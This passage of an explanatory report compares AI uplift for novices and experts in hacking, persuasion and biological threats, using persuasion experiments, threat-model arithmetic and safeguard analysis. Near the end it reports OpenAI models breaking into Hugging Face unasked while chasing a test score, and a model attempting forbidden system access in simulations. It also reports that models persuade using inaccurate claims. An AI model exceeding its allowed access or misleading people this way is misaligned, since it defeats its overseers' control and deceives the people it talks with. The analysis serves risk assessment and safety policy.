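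Direct comparisons with strong human hackers are few and mostly involve weaker models. GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the hardest capture-the-flag competitions of 2025, one place behind the team then ranked third in the world and ahead of the team ranked seventh. It was already competing with elite teams, but the third-ranked team's low finish shows how much results can vary from one contest to another. In the university competition that Tang, Janis and colleagues studied, the best agent would have come second. In the experiment by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, a person working without a model got the top score. We can't tell from these results how Astra or Mythos 5.2 would do.

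A more decisive experiment would give current models and several elite teams the same unfamiliar targets, with live defenders and no public record of the flaws. Winning a few times would be informative. If a model and five teams were equally good, the model would have a one-in-six chance of coming first on any one target, and its chance of coming first on two separate targets would be:

(1 ÷ 6)² ≈ 3%

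A model might still win only because it can try more things in the time allowed. The organisers could test for this by letting the people continue after the week ends. For example, a model might find 40 flaws in a week while the best team finds 10. If the team has found 38 of the model's 40 after six months, the model's advantage is mainly speed. If the team has found only 12 of them, and the model keeps making discoveries in tests on other software, it is probably finding flaws that the best people cannot.

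The organisers would also need to decide whether the teams could use AI. Following Vaccaro and colleagues' recommendation, they could compare elite teams with a model, elite teams without one, and the model alone. The unaided group may soon be the hardest to recruit, since leading hackers are unlikely to want to give up tools they use every day. Independent specialists could judge the methods without knowing who had used them, which would test the claim about new kinds of attack more fairly than a developer's own description does.

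### Finding flaws in order to fix them

A defender who finds an unknown flaw can have it fixed before anyone exploits it. After OpenAI's tests on the browser and operating system, Astra wrote reports on the flaws and proposed repairs, and OpenAI passed the findings to the software's maintainers. OpenAI says Mozilla released fixes after receiving the Firefox reports. OpenAI initially gave GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers who do defensive work.

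So far, the models' effect on defense may be easier to see than their effect on attacks. Martin reported in September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, and that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, and criminals may need longer to adopt new tools than software makers do.

Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, nonetheless expects AI to favour attackers, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely as attackers can. A fix also protects only those who install it. GPT-6 Cyber's 948 working attacks on Linux show how quickly a model can use a long list of known flaws to endanger anyone who has not updated, without discovering anything that human experts had missed.

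## Is AI more persuasive than ordinary people, or than the best persuaders?

In text conversations, AI models now change people's opinions more than ordinary people do, and more than the champion debaters and professional canvassers researchers have tested them against. The models seem to be more persuasive mainly because they supply more information in the same time. Most of their effect on opinions fades within months.

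In persuasion, a floor-raising gain lets an unskilled person persuade others competently, while a frontier-extending gain makes it possible to change beliefs or actions more than the best human persuaders can. A scale gain makes persuasion of the usual quality cheaper, as when a campaign holds a million conversations for the price of a thousand.

Assessors can test whether AI surpasses the best experts more easily in persuasion than in biology or hacking, because they can ask people for their opinion before and after a conversation and measure how much it changed. This doesn't require a specialist who can recognise a superior argument.

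### OpenAI's percentile test

In its safety report on the model o1, OpenAI (2024) described a test meant to show directly where its models rank among people in persuasiveness. Models wrote replies to existing posts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Human evaluators then rated the persuasiveness of these replies, and of replies written by people, on a scale from 1 to 5. From 3,000 ratings, OpenAI calculated the chance that a random model reply would outscore a random human one, and treated that chance as the model's percentile.

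Ars Technica's *OpenAI* reports that scores rose over time, from the 38th percentile for GPT-3.5 to the 77th for o1-mini and the high 80s for o1. OpenAI said that clear superhuman performance would begin above the 95th percentile.

Even a score of 95 would not have shown that a model beat the best people. Suppose that model and human scores follow bell curves of equal width. The gap between two random replies varies √2 times as much as a single reply does, so to win 95% of pairings, the model's average reply must lead the human average by:

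1.645 × √2 ≈ 2.33 standard deviations

That puts the model's average reply above 99% of human replies. But if each of the forum's 4 million members wrote one reply, about 40,000 of those replies would still beat the model's average. Also, the evaluators judged how persuasive a reply looked, and nobody measured whether it changed the original poster's mind.

### Experiments without human persuaders

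The largest experiment on AI persuasion measured changes of mind, but it had no human persuaders. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults to discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking with the model, for about nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

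A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by 11.8 percentage points. In a follow-up with an earlier version, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Models were more persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence than when told to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that models might surpass even elite persuaders because they can produce large amounts of information quickly.

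*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models in experiments with 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Scientific American describes a study in which more than 2,000 US adults talked with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Their preferences moved by a couple of points out of 100, which David Rand, one of the researchers, called "not a huge effect" but much larger than he would expect from advertisements.

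Professionals make campaign advertisements, but an advertisement can't answer a voter's questions. Those professionals might be more persuasive in conversation than their advertisements are, so these results don't show that a model is more persuasive than they are.

### Ordinary people and paid amateurs

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with ordinary people in 600 short debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each of the 900 participants argued an assigned side against another participant or GPT-4. Some of the human and GPT-4 opponents received personal details about the participant they were debating, such as age, gender and political affiliation.

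With those details, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds of moving participants towards its side than a human opponent without them (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). If ties are left out, GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two in this share of comparisons:

1.81 ÷ (1 + 1.81) ≈ 64%

Without personal details, GPT-4's advantage was 22% and could easily have been due to chance. The researchers originally reported that these details made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after they found a calculation error. The corrected result fits better with the small benefit from tailoring in the much larger 2025 study. Salvi and his co-authors measured opinions only up to the end of the debate, so their results don't show how long the effect lasted.

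*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled early research and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between models and people, with a standardised difference of 0.02. But results depended heavily on the model, the subject and the design of the conversation, so the average is a poor guide to what the strongest models can do.

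People may also try harder to persuade when they are paid for it. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,242 people. Quiz takers chose between two answers to each of ten questions while a persuader argued for the right or the wrong one. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and the human persuaders earned money for steering them.

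When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human persuader did. The gap was wider for wrong answers (45.7% vs. 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% vs. 85.1%). People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right, but accuracy fell to 55.1% on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer.

Claude's advantage started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each further question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. Quiz takers followed Claude's later advice less often if they had stayed confident of the right answer while it argued for the wrong one. In a follow-up experiment, another model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall advantage over the human persuaders from the first experiment.

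A newer experiment, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), found a larger lead, with models succeeding 83% of the time and people 65%. In one comparison, a record of helpfulness raised the models' success rate from 74% to 90% but did not change people's. A model might therefore become more or less persuasive with repeated use, depending on whether users mostly find it helpful or catch it misleading them.

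### Champions and professionals

Amateurs who are paid to persuade are still not experts, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI against much more skilled persuaders. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were writing to a person or a model. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policy positions for a median of 14 minutes.

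The researchers went to some trouble to give the humans a fair chance:

- They held a four-round tournament with 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against AI.
- They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation.
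- They brought 43 of the debaters back for eight hours of coaching. A special tool showed the debaters how far they had moved each person's opinion and what the AI would have written in their place.
- They hired 19 professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

All of these skilled groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives each group's effect on opinions compared with a neutral conversation.

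| Persuader | Number | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | Six models | About 12.9 |

The models' lead over every group was statistically significant. The debaters moved opinions almost twice as far as ordinary people did, so skill mattered. But the models' lead over the uncoached debaters (4.6 points) was larger than the debaters' lead over ordinary people (3.6 points).

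The researchers also estimated each person's effect, because a group average could obscure one exceptional persuader. No one's estimate exceeded the AI average. These estimates are rough, because each debater held only about 18 conversations before coaching, and the statistical method pulls uncertain estimates towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI average. About 16 would be expected by chance if every persuader were truly equal to AI, so these three are not evidence of an exceptional persuader.

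The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

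Other kinds of expert, such as salespeople, negotiators and politicians, might do better than the people in these experiments. The conversations were also in writing and between strangers, so the persuaders could not use their voice, their appearance or an existing relationship.

### Better arguments, or more of them?

The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write at human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.7 to 1.6.

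The restriction also cut the number of factual claims the models made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of people and versions of AI, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up. In the 2025 study, the most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce the least accurate information.

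A debater could in principle write as much as the AI. At the debaters' average pace, a 294-word reply would take:

294 ÷ 54 × 95 ≈ 517 seconds

That is almost nine minutes per reply. A conversation with the median six replies would take about 52 minutes at that rate, and few people would wait that long. Speed therefore raises the best result that one person can achieve in a live conversation.

Whether this extends the frontier depends on what a well-funded organisation could do without AI. A campaign might give its canvassers a library of prepared answers to paste, or put several writers behind one conversation. The experiments could not test these methods because the researchers had disabled pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations. The results are strong evidence that AI surpasses the best individuals tested at live written persuasion, but they don't show how it would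 compare with the best human team.

### What an unskilled operator can do

None of these experiments gave a model to ordinary people and measured how persuasive they became. But testing a model alone is better evidence of what novices could do with it in persuasion than in biology, because a persuasive model can do the work itself, as a hacking agent can.

The operator doesn't need much skill to instruct the model, either. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved opinions by 8.3 points. The best of the eight instructions, which asked for facts and evidence, moved them by 10.6 points. So anyone could get almost 80% of the best instruction's effect by typing the simpler one. The elite debaters also averaged 8.3 points in the later experiments, but the exact match is a coincidence because the two studies used different models and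 issues.

An operator might not need a leading model. The same researchers had a small model that anyone can download draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and used a second model to choose the most persuasive one. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. But the second model was also a version of GPT-4o, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations. The result therefore shows that selecting replies can make up for a weak model, but it doesn't show that a novice with a laptop could do this alone.

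The researchers paid people to turn up and talk, but a novice with no followers, contact list or advertising budget might have nobody to persuade. AI may therefore greatly improve a novice's skill at persuasion without increasing their influence much.

### From a survey to large-scale harm

The need for an audience is also the main reason to doubt that AI persuasion would do large-scale harm. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on the subject measures the attitudes of people who are required to view the message. Outside a paid survey, people can ignore it. Those who read it may soon return to their old opinion, or never act on the new one.

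There is direct evidence that AI can persuade people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested models on 14,779 UK adults. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition by entering their name and email address on a separate website. Persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

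Changing what people think and getting them to act seem to require different methods. Of eight strategies, giving information about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for collecting signatures. AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the cause, and changed behaviour mainly among those who did. There was also no statistically significant correlation between a condition's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing. This last result is weaker evidence because the two experiments had only 15 and 8 conditions, so a correlation would have had to reach about 0.5 and 0.7 respectively to be significant.

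A model that beats debaters at changing opinions might therefore not beat professionals at changing behaviour. The evidence that a model can beat professionals at this comes from the Save the Children experiment, which involved one charity and at most £1 per person.

Reach probably matters more than skill. Suppose that a campaign wants to raise average support for a policy by one point among 10 million voters, and that voters react as the participants did. If the vote takes place immediately after the conversations:

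- elite debaters would have to reach 1 ÷ 8.3, or about 12% of voters;
- AI would have to reach 1 ÷ 12.9, or about 8%.

At 14 minutes each, the debaters' 1.2 million conversations would take about 280,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 140 elite debaters, and there may not be that many for hire. AI could hold its 780,000 conversations in a few days, given enough computing power. Its greater persuasiveness reduces the number of conversations by about a third, but the campaign is practical because AI can hold so many at once. If the vote were ten months later, AI would have to reach more than half of all voters (1 ÷ 1.9), and the campaign would probably fail.

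Most campaigns would struggle to persuade even 8% of voters to discuss politics for 14 minutes, but it would be easier for a company whose chatbot people already use. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and that campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters. Repeated conversations might renew an effect that would otherwise fade, or gradually reduce the model's credibility, as happened to Claude during the quiz. The researchers leave this question for future work.

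The experiments make it plausible that AI could decide a close vote if someone can use it to reach enough people shortly beforehand. They provide little evidence that a single conversation can permanently change what most people believe.

### Why OpenAI removed its persuasion threshold

OpenAI (2023) included persuasion in the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* for catastrophic risks. The Decoder reported at the time that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected "superhuman persuasion" to arrive well before superhuman general intelligence. OpenAI rated each risk from Low to Critical, and its policy was to release only models rated Medium or below after safeguards were applied.

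The High level referred to the best human persuaders, and the Critical level above it referred to a skill beyond theirs. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi summarises High as roughly the skill of a "country-wide change agent". He quotes the definition of Critical as the ability to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest, which no human can do. OpenAI rated o1 Medium in December 2024 and noted that it did not outperform top human writers.

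Four months later, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The revised framework covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable, and OpenAI said persuasion did not fit these criteria. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would instead rely on its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

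Observers outside OpenAI disagreed about the decision. One critic told Fortune (2025) that it seemed a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. An AI safety researcher found it reasonable, because persuasion is a vaguer risk than help with a weapon and is hard to evaluate before release.

thezvi objected that OpenAI had not kept persuasion even as a topic for research. The only criterion he could see it failing was the last one, since persuasion takes time and people can in theory change their minds back. But he argued that people might not want to reverse the harm, because the model would have persuaded them not to. A sufficiently persuasive model could also convince its users that it was not dangerous.

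Later experiments support parts of both positions. AI's persuasive effect fades, which suggests that much of the harm from a single conversation is temporary, as OpenAI's criterion requires for leaving persuasion out. But a temporary change of opinion can decide an election, and the result stands after the effect fades. Researchers have also compared AI with expert persuaders using willing volunteers and no dangerous materials, which weakens the argument that persuasion is too hard to test. And models have now outperformed expert persuaders, which o1 had not done.

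The results of the 2026 experiments are still far from the old Critical level. Among people who began by opposing a policy position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group. That is a large difference, but more than half of those who talked to AI still did not support the position, and no one was asked to act against their own interest.

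OpenAI returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. It estimates how likely and severe the harm would be for biological and cyber risks, but does not yet do so for manipulation. It expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

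Monitoring suits cases where AI increases the scale of persuasion, because OpenAI may notice an account that holds thousands of political conversations. But this monitoring cannot detect a campaign that uses a model downloaded from elsewhere, and it cannot show before release whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last.

Five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a capability threshold for models with "powerful manipulative capabilities". Manipulation is narrower than persuasion, since an honest argument can also change someone's mind. A model could beat every debater by supplying accurate facts, without manipulating anyone, while a less persuasive model might deceive people. Assessors who compare models with human persuaders cannot distinguish these cases unless they also check whether the model's claims were true, as researchers did in both the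 2025 study and the comparison with experts.

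## How does the distinction change threat models and safeguards?

A threat model describes who might attack, what help they would have, and how much harm would follow. AI that raises novices to expert level mostly adds attackers with little skill or money, and broad filters can stop many of them. AI that surpasses the best experts makes a few capable attackers more destructive, and stopping them takes stronger security, vetted access and early detection. AI agents make the two kinds of gain harder to separate, because an agent that surpasses the best experts may also be easy for a novice to use.

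### Expected harm as a sum over groups

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, try to quantify threat models. They estimate the risk of misuse by multiplying the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They object that safety policies set thresholds for what a model can do without measuring risk, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it.

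Novices and experts differ in all four quantities, so it makes sense to do the multiplication separately for each group and add up the results:

expected harm per year = Σ (N × t × s × H)

For each group, N is the number of people, t is the chance that a given person tries in a year (or the average number of attempts per year, for people who try more than once), s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the average harm from a success.

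A floor-raising gain increases s for people who would otherwise almost always fail. A scale gain mainly increases t, because each attempt takes less time and money. A frontier-extending gain can increase H by making a worse attack possible, or increase s against targets that nobody could defeat before. AI might also make people more willing to try. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that AI could help attackers evade surveillance, which would weaken deterrence.

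The following numbers are invented, and the units of harm could stand for deaths, money or anything else.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of trying in a year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Attempts per year | 10 | 0.1 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 10% |
| Harm per success | 100 units | 100 units |
| Expected harm per year | 1 unit | 1 unit |

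Novices and experts start out equally dangerous, because an expert's attempt is 100 times as likely to succeed but experts make only a hundredth as many attempts. Different kinds of AI model would change each group's expected number of successes as follows.

| Effect of the model | Harm from novices | Harm from experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Novices succeed 1% of the time | 10 | 1 | 11 |
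| Novices succeed 10% of the time, like experts | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Experts make 10 times as many attempts | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Experts' attacks do 10 times the harm | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Experts' attacks do 1,000 times the harm | 1 | 1,000 | 1,001 |

Raising novices to expert level adds 99 units of harm a year. A frontier-extending gain adds more than that only if it makes experts' attacks more than 100 times as harmful. This break-even multiple is also the number of attempts novices make for each attempt by an expert. If experts were one-tenth as willing to attack as novices, it would rise to about 1,000.

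Expert substitution affects a group that this table leaves out. Suppose there are 100 competent teams, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attempting an attack in a given year, and each successful attack would do 10,000 units of harm. If they succeed only 0.1% of the time because they lack a rare specialist, they add 1 unit of expected harm a year. If a model replaces the specialist and they succeed 10% of the time, they add 100 units, as much as all the novices at expert level. A threat model that includes only novices and top experts would miss this increase.

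### Why the worst outcomes matter so much

Average harm doesn't show how harm is spread over time. One successful attack a year that does 100 units of harm has the same average as one attack a century that does 10,000. But defenders get many chances to learn from frequent smaller attacks, whereas there is about a 90% chance that any given decade will pass without a once-a-century attack. If society could recover from 100 units of harm but not from 10,000, the rare attack would be much worse.

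The worst outcomes are also the hardest to estimate. Suppose that a model lets the experts in the example carry out a new kind of attack. It would usually do 1,000 units of harm, but there is a 1% chance that it would do a million. The average harm per success is:

0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990

With one expert success a century, that comes to about 110 units a year, slightly more than the novices cause once they reach expert level. If the chance of the extreme outcome were 0.1% instead, the figure would be about 20, and the novices would be five times as dangerous as the experts. Researchers could not distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance by experiment here, so people who agree about everything measurable may still disagree about which gain matters more.

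### How physical obstacles divide the gains

An attack usually takes several steps, and AI doesn't help equally with all of them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) divides a biological attack into stages that must all succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. It concludes that even a great deal of help with the stages that depend on information may not raise this chance much if the physical stages remain very hard.

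This is right about the overall chance but can mislead about the risk. Suppose an attack has two stages that depend on information and two that depend on physical work, and a model raises anyone's chance of passing each information stage to 90%.

| Attacker | Chance at each information stage, without the model | Chance at each physical stage | Overall chance without the model | Overall chance with it |
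|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with few resources | 10% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.81% |
| Equipped team that lacks knowledge | 10% | 80% | 0.64% | 52% |
| Equipped team of experts | 80% | 80% | 41% | 52% |

The novice still fails more than 99% of the time, but the novice's chance of success has risen 81-fold, and so has the expected harm from novices. If novices made 10,000 attempts a year, about 81 would succeed instead of one. The team that lacked only knowledge gains by the same factor and now succeeds more often than not. The experts gain least because they already had most of the knowledge the model could provide.

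CSIS notes that AI cannot give an ordinary person the enriched uranium or specialised facilities needed for a nuclear weapon, but cites research arguing that it may reduce technical barriers for states that already have scientists and industry. Helping individual novices is therefore a minor concern for nuclear weapons compared with helping states that already have part of a programme in place.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests that design tools, automated laboratories and automated DNA synthesis could turn some of the physical obstacles into problems of information. A novice who could order a step as a service would no longer need the manual skill for it, and the first row of the table would start to resemble the second.

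### The case for worrying about experts first

Some people who work on biological risk think that trials with novices measure the wrong thing. They argue that experts can use a new AI capability before novices can, because experts know what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one. Experts can also do more serious harm. If they are right, a developer who waits for novices to succeed will find out about the danger after experts have been able to use the capability for some time.

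Two past cases offer some support, because neither fits the picture of a lone beginner. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained scientists among its members. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, but he died before he could be tried.

Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons and failed, despite its money and its scientists. The case shows that skilled people sometimes want to cause mass harm but may still lack a skill they need. It is therefore a better argument for testing whether models can substitute for experts than for testing whether they surpass the best specialists.

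A recent biology project is another example of AI helping experts first. CSIS describes work published in August 2026 in which researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the nearly 300 they tested were viable. The project needed expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory work, so a beginner with the same models could not have done it. A well-equipped laboratory could build on the work.

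The claim that experts *always* benefit first is harder to support. In RAND's hacking trial, AI helped novices more than technical participants on the easiest exercise, but in the later study of penetration testers, professionals gained a great deal. Task difficulty probably explains much of the difference, because experts have little room to improve on easy tasks and novices may be unable to use AI's help on hard ones.

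This also explains why safety policies seem to assume the opposite order, with lower biological thresholds for novices and upper ones for more skilled people. Known weapons are easier to make than new ones, so a model may well help a novice make a known weapon before it can help a skilled team make a new one. On any single task, though, the team will usually benefit first. The argument about timing is strongest for help to skilled people with known weapons, where the policies have a gap.

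### The case for worrying about novices first

The opposing argument is mostly about numbers. Suppose that one person in a million would kill millions of people if they could. The United States has more than 300 million people, so about 300 would be willing. If 200,000 people in the country have doctorates in biology, the expected number of willing biologists is only 0.2.

Novices would then outnumber experts by 1,500 to 1, but they would not necessarily pose the greater danger. The two groups would be equally dangerous if a willing expert succeeded 15 times as often as a willing novice and did 100 times as much harm with each success. Most of the 300 would also lack the basic technical background that the thresholds assume. If one in ten had it, the ratio would fall to 150 to 1.

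Novices may also be more willing to attack than experts. Becoming an expert takes years, during which a person may lose interest in mass harm, build a career they want to protect, or draw the attention of colleagues. If long training weeds out some of the people with the worst intentions, a model that makes training unnecessary removes an unintended safeguard. This effect is plausible, but there have been too few attackers to measure its strength.

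Murray, Barrett and their co-authors note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk without AI. It doesn't show whether few people try or few succeed. One success a century could come from ten attempts a year that almost always fail, or from one attempt every fifty years that succeeds half the time. If AI made nearly every attempt succeed, attacks would become about 1,000 times as frequent in the first case but only twice as frequent in the second. Counts of failed and abandoned plots would therefore be more useful for estimating the danger of a floor-raising gain than another test of the model would.

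### What the attempts to measure it have found

Cybersecurity has more attacks to learn from, and *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) describes both effects there. A technology that lowers the technical barrier increases the number and typical size of attacks, while one that appeals to someone both very capable and very malicious increases the damage. The paper also argues that a capability matters only if attackers want it, and suggests that AI's skill at writing phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, may matter less than tests imply.

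SaferAI later tried to estimate the effects in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. In seven of the nine models, the AI of autumn 2025 increased expected annual losses, and the largest proportional increase was in amateur phishing. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier paper, because a large proportional increase in a small loss can still add little in absolute terms.

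The researchers found that AI did not consistently help low-skilled attackers more than high-skilled ones, or the reverse. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the increase in risk. This is evidence against using one kind of capability gain as a proxy for the other, at least in cybersecurity.

The study is weak evidence about the size of any effect, however. Most of the estimates came from language models simulating experts. Nine human experts estimated the effects for only one kind of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, and they expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts did. The simulated experts' estimates even implied that AI would reduce the risk from state espionage, partly because they expected AI tools to hinder a skilled team. Murray, Quarks and their co-authors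 call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. AI has also become far better at hacking since then.

The pattern of disagreement may outlast the estimates. The human experts' estimates varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chance of success. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the other quantities have no upper limit. Still, better uplift trials alone will not settle the dispute between the two sides, because the trials measure the chance of success and the dispute is mainly about how many people would try and how much harm they would do.

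On present evidence, threat models for harms that experts can already cause are better based on how many people could cause them, provided that novices can overcome the physical obstacles. If nobody can yet cause a harm, it is better to focus on experts, because they would probably be the first to use a system that needs skilled supervision.

### When an agent does the work

Both sides of the dispute assume that the user's skill limits what a model can do for them. That assumption holds less well for an agent that plans the work, carries it out and corrects its own mistakes. CSIS observes that in some domains AI can complete most or all of the steps to a harmful outcome by itself.

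If the user's skill hardly matters, the chance of success becomes similar for every group, and a single advance can raise the floor and extend the frontier together. Suppose that an agent succeeds in 10% of attempts whoever runs it, and that it can carry out a new kind of attack that does ten times the harm, or 1,000 units. With the numbers of attempts from the earlier example, the expected harm per year is:

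- from novices, 10 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 1,000 units;
- from experts, 0.1 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 10 units.

Raising novices to expert level added 99 units by itself, and making the experts' attacks ten times as harmful added 9. The agent does both and adds 1,008, because the million novices can also carry out the new attack. An assessor who measured the two gains separately and added them up would underestimate the danger by a factor of more than nine.

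Hacking comes closest to combining the two kinds of gain, because agents can already complete whole attacks from instructions that need no expertise. It is less clear that agents can do what the best human hackers cannot, and skilled people may still get more out of an agent than beginners do. Biology is further off because someone still has to do the laboratory work.

As skill matters less, an attacker's motive, money and access to a capable model matter more, because an agent cannot supply them. The relevant group is then the people who can get hold of the agent, rather than those with a certain level of training. A developer directly controls the size of that group, as long as nobody steals the model or releases an equally capable one for anyone to download.

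*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) names offensive cyber operations as the chief current concern about malicious use of AI agents, but adds that attackers may also hijack other people's agents. A hijacked agent may have access to private data, and one that works inside an AI company could help a thief steal models and code. The attacker then gains the owner's access as well as the agent's skill.

There may also be no human attacker. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test, and nobody had asked them to attack the company. OpenAI now treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate pathways to severe cyber harm. In a simulation based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach forbidden systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The chance of such an attempt depends on how the model behaves,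 so monitoring and isolating the model can reduce it, but checking users' identities does not.

### Filters for the many

Each term in the formula suggests a kind of safeguard, and how well each safeguard works depends on who the attacker is. Restricting access reduces the number of people who can use the model. Monitoring accounts can deter attempts, filters make attempts less likely to succeed, and detecting an attack early limits the harm.

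Filters protect better against novices than against expert teams, who have more time, money and staff to spend on getting around them. Suppose a filter stops 95% of novices from getting dangerous help but only 20% of expert teams. If a floor-raising gain would have added 99 units of harm a year through novices, the filter leaves about 5. If a frontier-extending gain would have added the same 99 through expert teams, the filter leaves about 79.

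Filters also detect known dangers more easily than new ones, because developers can train them on topics that specialists already know to be dangerous. Work towards a new weapon may look like ordinary research until late in the process, so a filter that covers it must cover more subjects and will hinder more legitimate scientists.

Even a perfect filter removes only the help that comes from the model. Suppose that a novice has a 50% chance of getting past some obstacle with a model's help and an independent 20% chance of getting past it some other way. The chance that at least one route works is:

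0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 60%

Blocking the model only reduces this to 20%. Screening orders at companies that make DNA, by contrast, applies however the customer got the information. CSIS recommends aiming each safeguard at the barrier that AI weakens, and its examples include screening customers and genetic sequences. It notes that the US government is more than a year late in updating its framework for this screening.

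### Stronger protection against the few

Anthropic ties its recommendations to the kind of attacker. For each capability threshold, its safety policy lists the company's own plans and the protections it recommends to the whole industry. The table summarises the entries for known and new chemical and biological weapons.

| | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who must not become significantly more dangerous | Individuals and relatively small teams | Threat actors in general, including well-resourced ones |
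| Recommended limits on use | Restrictions or rapid detection that are hard to evade reliably | Similar measures to a higher standard |
| Recommended protection against theft | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Security roughly at RAND's level SL4 |
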